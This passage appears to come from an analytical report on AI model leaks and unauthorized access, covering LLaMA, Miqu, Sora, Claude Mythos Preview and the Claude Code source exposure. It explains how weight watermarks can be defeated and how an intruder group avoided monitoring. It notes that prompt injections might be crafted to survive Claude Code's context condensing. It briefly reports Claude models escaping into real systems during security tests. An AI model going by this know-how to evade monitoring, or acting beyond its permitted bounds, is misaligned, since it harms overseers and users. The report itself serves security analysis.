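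Meta had therefore dropped the barrier that failed in March and decided to let strangers have the weights. It could instead have repaired the barrier by vetting researchers more strictly or keeping the weights on its own servers.

The best evidence that the leak influenced this decision comes from LeCun. He told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging the company to open the model. A law firm, for example, might want to train its own version and keep control of it. The messages led to weekly calls where the leaders argued over whether to open the next release. Some executives worried that nobody would pay for a model they had once got free, or that someone would use it for hacking. Zuckerberg eventually settled the argument, with LeCun and Pineau on his side.

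Pineau's change of position fits this account. In the spring she said that full openness was not yet responsible, but by midsummer she supported the open release of Llama 2. Her statements do not show whether she had changed her mind about openness or was satisfied by the model's additional safety work.

But Meta had reasons to open its models before anyone leaked LLaMA. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its work, and Zuckerberg said it would. Galactica had been open too. By 2023 Meta was behind OpenAI and hoped that thousands of outside developers would help it catch up. That June, Zuckerberg argued that openness would bring useful feedback on safety and that current models were too limited to pose much danger, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. He added that Meta would have to reconsider if it came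 close to superintelligence. The next year he also gave commercial reasons, such as recruiting researchers and making Meta's software an industry standard, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI*.

The leak probably helped the case for releasing Llama 2 openly by showing Meta how many people wanted the weights and letting it watch what they did with them. LeCun recalled these events more than a year later, after his side had won, and may have overemphasized the enthusiastic messages. Nothing Zuckerberg, LeCun or Pineau said shows that Meta would have kept Llama 2 closed if LLaMA had never leaked.

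Meta's policy in 2026 is to decide model by model whether to release weights. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the company had mixed open and closed releases over the previous year. That month Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models that run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, which it did on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The license lets many developers use it free, with some commercial limits.

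Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and reported that the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. In 2023, Meta had mainly vetted the people who asked for LLaMA. Vetting the model itself, as Meta did in 2026, makes more sense when the weights will reach everyone anyway. But the vetting has to be right the first time, because Meta cannot recall Muse Spark Open, just as it could not recall LLaMA.

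### How users traced Miqu to Mistral

A language model built on Llama 2 was soon leaked too. On about January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model, called miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. People who tried the model were impressed. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on one test.

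The upload did not name the model's developer, but one clue was that Miqu took instructions in the same layout as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name was short for "Mistral quantized". Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model for publicity. The suspicion had some basis, since The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* noted that the company had released its previous model, Mixtral, as a torrent.

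*Quantization* makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. LLaMA's four models had about 118 billion weights in total and took up about 235 gigabytes, which is two bytes, or 16 bits, per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. To convert 16-bit weights to four bits, a program might divide them into small blocks, choose 16 evenly spaced values for each block and round every weight to the nearest one. If the values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0137 becomes 0.01 and one of 0.0162 becomes 0.02.

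A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four, plus a little for the data stored with each block of weights. The smaller size can let it run on a hobbyist's computer. The rounding errors are small and tend to cancel out, so the model usually gives slightly worse answers but remains recognizably the same.

Rounding cannot be undone, because nobody can tell from 0.01 whether the original was 0.0137 or 0.0094. Soon after the leak, users converted Miqu back to the 16-bit format, which did not restore the lost precision but made the weights convenient to fine-tune. Leaking a quantized model therefore gives away most of what makes the original useful.

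### What Mistral said and asked for

On January 31, Arthur Mensch confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed a customer's employee for the leak. He called it an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly", and said the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

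Mensch also appears to have commented on the Hugging Face page. He suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not ask for the files to be taken down. The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have Miqu removed. Trying might have achieved little, since copies were already circulating and Meta's notices had done little to stop LLaMA from spreading. Mistral also hoped to win over open-source developers, and threatening them could have hurt that effort.

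Most users who replied in *Might consider attribution* enjoyed the joke. One asked Mensch to publish the full-precision version now that the secret was out. Another was furious with the other users, arguing that Mistral might have had good reasons not to release the model, such as faults it had not yet fixed, and that people who had received stolen work had no business demanding more of it.

Mensch's post announced no change in how Mistral shared unreleased models. The most obvious changes would have been to choose early customers more carefully or to let them use models only on Mistral's servers. The post presented the leak as a minor embarrassment involving an outdated model, which made it easy to avoid discussing either change.

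### How a mark can identify a leaker

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model to show where it came from. A watermark shared by every copy lets the developer prove that a leaked model is its own. If each customer's copy carries a different watermark, it is also a *fingerprint* that can show whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say which kind Mistral had used, or whether the watermark was how he knew that a customer's employee was responsible.

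Suppose Larkfield lends a model to 20 customers. It gives each customer a number and hides it in the weights of that customer's copy as a series of bits (binary digits). Four bits allow only 16 different numbers, so Larkfield needs at least five, which allow 32. To hide each bit, it picks a weight from a secret list and raises it slightly for a 1 or lowers it slightly for a 0. If a copy appears online, Larkfield compares the listed weights with those in its unmarked original to read the customer's number.

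Quantization can damage the mark, because rounding may erase or reverse a tiny change. Suppose Larkfield misreads one changed weight in five after rounding. If it used one weight per bit, it would read all five bits correctly only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Since 20 of the 32 possible numbers belong to customers, many of the mistakes would incriminate an innocent customer.

Larkfield can solve this by hiding each bit in 25 weights and taking a majority vote, so a bit comes out wrong only if at least 13 of the 25 do. If the errors are independent, that happens less than once in 2,000 times, and Larkfield reads the whole number correctly about 99.8% of the time. The mark then takes up 125 weights in a model with 70 billion.

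Someone who knows about the mark can damage it more than rounding does. Two customers who compare their copies will see where they differ, and can mix the weights so that the number identifies neither of them. Fine-tuning also shifts the weights, usually by small amounts, and Larkfield would need more repetition for the mark to survive a lot of it. If Larkfield later publishes the unmarked original, anyone with a marked copy can subtract the original to find the changes.

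Larkfield could instead put the mark in the model's behavior by training each customer's copy to give a particular answer to a secret nonsense question. Quantization is meant to preserve behavior, so a well-learned answer would probably survive it. Larkfield could also test a suspicious website by asking the question, without seeing the model's weights. However, further training may make the model forget the answer, and a wary operator may filter out strange questions. The users who recognized Mistral's layout in Miqu relied on a similar clue, though Mistral had presumably not put it there for that purpose.

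Some Hugging Face users wondered whether the leaker had quantized Miqu to destroy the watermark. Another user replied that Mistral itself had given its partners a quantized version. These were guesses, but Mensch described the leaked copy as quantized and watermarked, which fits the reply better because it implies that the watermark was still there.

Meta does not seem to have marked LLaMA in this way. Di Ferrante found that the leaked files matched the official ones, and copies with different marks would not have matched if he checked every weight. Meta may have learned as much from the download link as it would have from a fingerprint, but only because the leaker forgot to delete the link. A mark in the weights is much harder to leave out, by accident or on purpose. Even so, Meta could only have used it to trace the leak to a customer or researcher afterwards, not to recall any copies.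 As a barrier, a mark is mainly useful for discouraging leaks, which works only if people know about it.

### Were these near misses?

For LLaMA, the barrier that failed was the approval process, together with the recipients' duty not to share the weights. Meta examined applicants individually, disabled the leaked link within hours and sent takedown notices for weeks, so it very likely cared where the weights went. It could still say that it never expected this barrier to hold, and the senators thought it should not have expected that.

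Mistral's barrier was its arrangement with early customers. Mensch did not describe its terms, but he said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that it was not relying heavily on the arrangement. However, he had a reason to make the leak sound unimportant. The watermark is better evidence than his remark, because Mistral had to add it before the leak, and it suggests that the company did care where its copies went.

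No second barrier stopped anyone from using the leaked weights, but in both cases the harm was limited because the models added little to what people could already do. LLaMA was hard to use and not very capable. Miqu was considerably stronger, but it was an old model built from one that was already public, and anyone could already use GPT-4, although with OpenAI's filters. The senators mentioned people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. More seriously, Goldman cites a Reuters report of November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. That work may not have depended on the leak, since Meta had openly released Llama 2 long before the report.

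The factors that limited the harm from the LLaMA and Miqu leaks would not protect a stronger model. LLaMA became easier to run within days, and outsiders soon did much of the tuning that Meta had left undone, producing chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Miqu was outdated when it leaked, but an early-access customer might just as easily receive a developer's newest model.

LLaMA is the better example of a near miss, because Clark's point about unknown capabilities applied when it leaked, even though the model later turned out to be fairly harmless. Miqu was closer to a harmless deviation for the public, because its abilities were no longer new. The leak was still a commercial loss for Mistral, since users could download a model that matched or beat Mixtral, its strongest open model, in most of the early tests.

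The warning also applies differently to each company. Meta made Llama 2 public, so no researcher could leak it, and the failure of the old approval process has little bearing on the danger from that model. That failure would be relevant to Meta's later closed models if the company ever shared their weights with outsiders. For Mistral, the risk depends on whether its early customers still receive the weights or only hosted access.

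## Sora and Claude Mythos Preview, where access could be switched off

OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the weights of Sora or Claude Mythos Preview, so people who gained access without permission could use the models but couldn't keep copies. Each company could cut off access once it learned of the unauthorized use. By then, strangers had been making videos with Sora for about three hours, and a private group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

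### What a developer can take back

Because revocation stops future requests but can't recall saved answers, its value depends on how soon the developer notices the misuse.

Suppose a thief gets a token for Larkfield's hacking model at nine on Monday morning. Larkfield notices at nine on Thursday morning and takes an hour to cancel the token, so the thief has access to the model for 73 hours. Noticing the theft twice as fast would cut that access by a day and a half, while canceling the token twice as fast would cut it by only half an hour.

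The damage also depends on what the model produces. A thief who floods a website with fake videos does more harm the longer he has access, so Larkfield can prevent a lot of harm by cutting him off on Thursday. But a thief trying to break into one hospital's network may need only one good answer, which he could have by Monday afternoon. If Larkfield kept a record of his requests, it can still help the hospital, because the record may show which flaw to fix.

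### The artists' complaint and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. It then gave access to selected artists and to red teamers, who look for weaknesses in a system before the public uses it. SiliconANGLE reported that on November 26, about 20 of the artists opened Sora to everyone through a page on Hugging Face. Visitors could type a description and get a clip up to ten seconds long.

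Tibor Blaho, an AI developer, examined the page's code and found that it sent each request to OpenAI's API with login data stored on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The page held no copy of Sora, and visitors were in effect using the artists' access.

They explained why in a letter on the same page, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised to treat them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but that hundreds of artists were instead finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI planned to screen films by a few of them, chosen through a competition, but the artists considered this a small reward compared with the publicity the company would get. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before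 they could share it. They concluded that the company was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists.

The signatories did not oppose AI art, and said OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had. They recommended open-source video generators such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, but acknowledged that many artists lack the hardware or the skill to run them. They said they wanted to let everyone try what OpenAI had offered to about 300 artists.

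Two weeks later, Elwes (2024) gave another reason in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs was not off limits to OpenAI. The original letter had mentioned training data only in passing. Elwes's argument is about fairness, and it would apply equally to a model that was dangerous to share.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use Sora. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had been glad to offer free access and would keep supporting the artists through grants and events. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said the artists only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details during development.

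Most of this does not contradict the letter, since people can volunteer for unpaid work and still resent the terms. The two sides seem to disagree about the approval rule, which is not on OpenAI's short list of duties unless the company regarded every unapproved video as confidential. A company can reasonably check clips from an unfinished product, because a harmful one could spread quickly. But the same check would let OpenAI hold back clips that made Sora look bad, as the artists suspected.

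### Three hours and 217 videos

According to Goldman, one visitor to the page urged people on X to try it at once because it could be shut down at any time. Long queues formed, and Elwes counted 217 videos before OpenAI cut off access. Each was ten seconds or less, so together they amounted to no more than about 36 minutes of footage. The videos later disappeared from the page, but by then people had posted some of them elsewhere.

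OpenAI shut off access for every artist, not just the accounts that the protesters had shared. The Independent's *OpenAI's powerful video tool leaked by frustrated artists* reported that it paused the whole early access program. The spokesperson called this a temporary measure "while we look into this" but didn't promise to publish the company's findings. The pause may have been unfair to artists who had kept to the terms, but it was a reliable way to end the leak while OpenAI was still working out whose access the page used.

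The protesters had expected to lose their access, and Elwes wrote that they had decided to "burn their tokens". The threat of revocation only deters testers who want to keep their access. OpenAI was not paying these artists and they disliked the program, so they had little to lose by leaving it.

By December 10, two weeks after the protest, OpenAI had released Sora to paying ChatGPT users. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that the company would not let most users make videos of people while it monitored for misuse. A small set of invited testers could make them, so OpenAI evidently still trusted some outsiders with abilities it withheld from the public. The launch was probably not a response to the leak, because The Decoder had already mentioned reports that a faster version was coming soon.

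OpenAI mentioned no new terms for testers in its reply to the artists, and the launch made the old terms less important. The company also kept promoting Sora through artists. OpenAI's *Lyndon Barrois & Sora* (2024), published on December 9, quotes Barrois, who liked being able to make things without going through a studio. Barrois may well have meant it, but this is the kind of publicity the protesters had in mind. OpenAI later withdrew Sora, which has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

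### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

The 36 minutes of Sora video were little cause for concern. Anthropic had a stronger reason to control who used Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that in testing the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one browser, it combined four flaws into an attack that escaped two sandboxes, the protective layers that keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find ways of taking over computers remotely, left it running overnight, and had working attacks by morning.

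Anthropic therefore offered the model only for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. The program began with 11 outside partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and about 40 other organizations.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used a preview of Mythos to identify and fix 271 flaws. An attacker would still have to turn such flaws into working attacks, but finding them is the first step. Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating what Mythos could do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Mozilla's experience is better evidence than either company's opinion, because Altman sells competing models and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its own sound powerful.

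### The group that got in through a contractor

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a contractor who had permission to use Anthropic's models to evaluate them. The group found Mythos with the help of details leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers.

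Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which is good evidence that the group had access. It is less certain what the group did with that access, because the account comes from one person, who asked Bloomberg for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

That person said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. Its members collect information about unreleased models as a hobby, and they reportedly had access to several others from Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's article at length, adds that they had given Mythos no cybersecurity tasks. They asked it for things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

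Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. A small number of vendors help the company develop its models, according to *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in Citizen Digital.

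The group therefore did not get in through one of the companies Anthropic had carefully chosen to receive Mythos. Some workers at Anthropic's suppliers could also access the model. The Next Web blamed the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". He presumably meant that Anthropic had rules about who could use Mythos but had not built its systems to enforce them everywhere.

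A Slashdot commenter asked why Anthropic had not simply created a separate permission for Mythos. The commenter was guessing about the company's systems, but the guess fits the reported facts. If a contractor hired to evaluate some models could use others by working out where they were, the contractor's permission was too broad, and Anthropic was relying on the contractor not knowing where to look.

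### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic gave more details on August 14 in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They had used the key to run models that were not part of their work. The access route was open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the access route the same day. Nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

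This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. Both accounts describe contractors, Mythos Preview and a period of about two weeks, and in both Anthropic seems to have heard about it from outside the company in April. But the accounts differ in places. The Next Web's summary does not mention the online forum, and Bloomberg's source described one contractor who already had permission to use Anthropic's models, while Anthropic described several who had obtained a key through a flaw. The source may have simplified the story, or there may have been two incidents.

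If there was only one, the group probably lost its access sooner than some reports implied. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but cited Bloomberg's April 21 article for this. Anthropic knew about the access by then, because it commented on the story, so a response within 90 minutes would have ended the access by April 22 at the latest.

The Risk Report also described a larger problem on the same platforms, where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop the models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not cover these platforms. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the filters left no record to review.

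Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for, and Anthropic admitted that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview also used it without the biological filters.

Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from contractors hired to try to make the models misbehave. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either peaceful or harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about biological weapons, but less so about Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems, because the company had published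 a Risk Report in February without considering these platforms. It now says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. That assumption is hard for outsiders to check. But Anthropic published more about this incident than OpenAI, Meta or Mistral did about theirs, and some of what it published was embarrassing.

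### What changed for vendors and partners

According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the flaw that had given contractors the key, and the gap in the biological filters ended in April. Neither fix changes whom a vendor may hire. If the vendors' screening is still as weak as it was, Anthropic depends on its technical controls to limit what a badly chosen contractor can do.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found that concern about cyberattacks had influenced Anthropic's decisions about monitoring and about keeping users' data. Records are useful because a request to build a website looks innocent by itself, but a contractor who was hired to rate medical answers and builds websites every night does not. The commentary also points out that Anthropic's safety policy has no formal threshold for hacking ability, although this was the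 reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reported that about 150 more organizations were getting Mythos by joining Project Glasswing, which would bring the total to roughly 200. David Lindner, the security officer who thought a leak was inevitable, had told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each added organization made a leak more likely. If each had a 1% yearly risk of failure, the figure invented for the Larkfield laboratories example, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 39% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200. The expansion may have been worthwhile, because more defenders find more flaws, but Anthropic would need to be better at noticing intruders with 200 partners than with 50.

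Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during security tests because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. Stricter checks on contractors would not have helped, since these incidents involved models getting out rather than people getting in. In both kinds of incident, though, Anthropic relied on a barrier that another company had to maintain.

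### Comparing three hours with fourteen days

The group appears to have used Mythos Preview for fourteen days, 112 times as long as the three hours the public used Sora. This ratio doesn't measure how well the two companies notice misuse.

The three hours run from when the artists opened their page to when OpenAI blocked it, including the time OpenAI took to notice, decide and act. The fourteen days run from April 7, when the group reportedly first used Mythos, to April 21, when Bloomberg published its article. Anthropic may have known earlier, since reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish and the tip may have come from somebody else. Nobody has published exactly when Anthropic found out. The Risk Report's "roughly two weeks" supports that approximate length only if it describes the same incident.

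OpenAI's leak was also much easier to notice, because the artists wrote the company an open letter and publicized what they were doing as widely as they could. The Mythos group kept its access private and chose tasks that would not attract attention. Three hours is therefore a reasonable estimate of how quickly OpenAI could react to a public protest, but it doesn't show how long a quiet intruder could have used Sora.

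The 90 minutes covers only the time Anthropic took to contain the problem after learning of it. If the contractors had access to Mythos for two weeks, those 90 minutes were less than half a percent of that time. An instant response would have made little difference, just as Larkfield gained only half an hour by canceling tokens faster.

Anthropic's response to the US export order in June showed that it could also cut off far more people quickly. On June 12 the Commerce Department told it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Users worldwide lost access within hours, except for the early testers who kept the preview version. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office records that a set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, the preview's successor, on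 June 26 and that the government lifted the restrictions four days later.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off many Americans, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users the order covered. OpenAI had similarly paused access for every artist. A developer can shut off a whole service without knowing much about its users, but to remove only an intruder, it has to know which requests are the intruder's.

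### How close each came to serious harm

The artists' agreement not to share their access was the barrier that failed for Sora. OpenAI relied on it enough to react within hours when the artists broke it, although they had less reason to keep it than a paying customer would.

Revoking access limited the harm, as OpenAI intended. It also helped that the artists wanted attention and had no wish to make fraudulent videos. Every request went through OpenAI's servers, so any filters there would still have applied. Elwes complained that the program was "safety taped", which suggests that there were filters.

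The same limits would probably hold if other testers protested in public, even with a stronger model. Sora could have done some harm in three hours, since one convincing video of a politician can spread widely, and OpenAI was worried enough about videos of people to restrict them at launch. But short clips made in public by people waiting in a queue are unlikely to cause a disaster. The protest was closer to a harmless deviation than to a near miss, and OpenAI also learned from it how fast it could shut Sora down.

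The control that failed with Mythos Preview should have limited contractors to the models they were working on. Anthropic can't say it never relied on this restriction, because it had said publicly that the model was too dangerous for general release.

The harm was small mainly because of what the group chose to do. It had access to the model from the first day, when the defenders in Project Glasswing had barely started fixing flaws and an attacker would have gained the most. Anthropic revoked access after about fourteen nights, which was too late to matter much, since its own engineers had received working attacks from the model after one night.

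Fear of getting caught may also have limited the harm. If the group avoided hacking tasks because it expected Anthropic to notice them, then Anthropic's monitoring contributed to the good outcome even though it caught no one, and the episode was a little less lucky than it looks. But deterrence depends on what people believe about the monitoring, and the gap in the biological filters shows that Anthropic was watching its contractors less closely than they might have assumed.

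There is some evidence that nobody did anything worse with the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found no malicious activity on Mythos. But the company can only report the misuse it detects, and it had not detected this group. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, Mythos had "already been breached by China", but he offered no evidence that this had happened. His reasoning does show that a spy agency could have done what the hobbyists did without difficulty, and it would have had no reason to show the results to a journalist.

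The group behaved well, but Anthropic cannot count on that next time, so Mythos Preview is a clearer near miss than LLaMA. The danger was smaller if Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, but Mozilla's 271 fixes make it hard to dismiss entirely.

### Whether revocation is a barrier if an outsider has to notice

Revoking access works well, but someone first has to notice the unauthorized use. OpenAI and Anthropic were both able to revoke access, but neither case shows that they could detect unauthorized use themselves. The artists announced their own leak, and Anthropic learned about the contractors from a tip.

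Tips are a normal part of security, and receiving one doesn't by itself reflect badly on Anthropic. Companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and a developer should make reporting easy. But a tip requires someone who knows about the misuse and wants to reveal it. Hobbyists tend to talk, and this group gave a journalist a demonstration. Criminals who had found the same way in would have kept quiet, so relying on tips gives a developer the least protection against the most dangerous intruders.

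The defender could also say that the monitoring missed the group only because it was harmless. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring flags 5% of hacking requests but only one in 10,000 requests to build a website. A group that sends 50 website requests a day for fourteen days has about a 93% chance of never being flagged. If the group sent 50 hacking requests a day instead, it would have about an 8% chance of getting through the first day unflagged. Larkfield could therefore miss hobbyists for weeks and still catch most criminals within a day.

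This is the better defense, so the two weeks of website building that went unnoticed do not prove that Anthropic would have missed an attack for that long. But it works only if the monitoring covers the traffic, and Anthropic had left contractors out of at least one of its safeguards for eleven months. A day may also be too long when the model can produce a working attack overnight.

Larkfield can rely less on noticing unauthorized access. It could make tokens expire every evening unless the user proves their identity again, which would lock out a thief who has only the token, even if nobody knows about the theft. That would not stop a contractor who logs in legitimately and then uses the wrong model, so Larkfield also needs a separate permission for each model, given only to people whose work requires it. It could then set an alarm for any attempt to use a model without permission, even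 if the request itself is harmless, such as asking the hacking model to build a website.

Anthropic may have become better at noticing intruders since April. In October, the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through what *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as third-party software. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company cut off the access that day, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), but Cathedral's agents had already reached pay details and internal messages, and Anthropic could not undo that. The episode is only indirect evidence about how Anthropic monitors its models.

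## Claude Code's source and the Mythos drafts, published by mistake

In the last week of March 2026, Anthropic twice put private files where anyone could download them by mistake. The first batch, from its website, included a draft post about Claude Mythos. The second, five days later, was the source code of Claude Code. Nobody broke in or misused a password, so stricter vetting of contractors or closer monitoring of accounts would not have prevented either release.

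### Drafts that were public by default

Companies usually run their websites with a content management system (CMS), which is software for writing and publishing content. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic's CMS kept all the website's files in one central store that required no login. Every file was public unless somebody marked it private.

A draft could therefore be public even though no page on the website linked to it. Anyone with some technical knowledge could list the files in the store and request them. An employee who forgot the privacy setting had no reason to notice, because the website looked normal.

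Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the files separately. Pauwels, who reviewed them at Fortune's request, counted close to 3,000 that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. Many were leftover banners and logos. Others were more private, such as an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a plan for a retreat at an 18th-century English manor where the heads of European companies would see unreleased Claude features.

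The most important find was the draft about Mythos. It described a new class of model, larger and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus models and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", as Nolan reported. It also set out a plan to let defenders use the model first. Readers learned this 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The draft gave people who hunt for unreleased models a name to look for, but no published account connects it with the group that later got into Mythos Preview.

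Fortune told Anthropic about the store on March 26, and the company closed it to the public that day. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or its AI systems, and confirmed it was testing the model. In its statements to Fortune, Anthropic did not say how long the files had been public or who else might have copied them.

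"Human error" is accurate, but the default setting was a latent condition that made the error likely. If Larkfield's staff upload 500 confidential files in a year and remember to mark 99% of them private, they have done a tedious task well, but five confidential files are still public.

### How version 2.1.88 exposed the source code

Programmers get much of their software from *package registries*, public collections of programs that anyone can download with one command. Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, the main registry for programs written in JavaScript. Anyone who downloads a package from npm can look at the files inside it.

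Anthropic's staff write Claude Code in TypeScript, a variety of JavaScript, using separate files with comments and descriptive names. Before a release, a program called a *bundler* combines the files, removes whatever the computer doesn't need, and shortens names, so a function named "checkPermission" might become "q7". The bundled program works just as well but is very hard to read.

This also makes the program hard to repair. When it crashes, the error report might give the location as character 48,211 of line 1, which is little help to a programmer. A *source map* is a file that matches such a location to a line in the original files. It can also contain the full text of those files, so that the programmer can see the faulty line. Including the text is convenient inside a company, but anyone else who gets the map then has the source code.

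Bun, the bundler Anthropic used, creates source maps by default, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code went to npm with the map still in the package. Trend Micro, a security company, found that this 59.8-megabyte file contained the complete original code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The file also pointed to an archive of the code in Anthropic's cloud storage, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported, and anyone could download the archive. Anthropic therefore seems to have made two mistakes, because withdrawing the package would not have blocked access to the archive.

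*Inside Claude Code* dates the release to March 30. On March 31 Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, announced the discovery on X in a post that got more than 28 million views. Jenkins (2026) suggests in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that the file's large size helped Shou spot it quickly. Anthropic removed the version from npm and replaced it with a clean one, according to Heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source*.

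Anthropic said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan noted that it exposed only the harness, not Claude's weights.

Some programmers thought the leak hardly mattered. One wrote online that "anyone who really wanted that already had it", because every user's computer held the bundled program, which included Anthropic's instructions to the model in readable form. InfoQ replied that the original names, comments and file structure make the code far easier to understand. The code also contained dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Competitors could treat these as a list of Anthropic's plans, though not a reliable one. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that 90% of the team's experiments never reach users, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At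 Least 8 Unreleased Features*.

The code might also help people attack Claude Code's users. Strangers can hide instructions for the model in files that Claude Code reads. In a long session, Claude Code condenses older text to make room, which might remove the hidden instructions. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could now study how the condensing works and write instructions that survive it. This advantage should shrink as Anthropic changes the product.

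### Copies, takedowns and fake copies

Programmers copied the code to GitHub within hours. The Hacker News counted 82,000 *forks* (personal copies made by GitHub users) of one public copy.

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. Anthropic listed one project and nearly 100 of its forks, but also claimed that "all or most of the forks" infringed to the same extent, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026).

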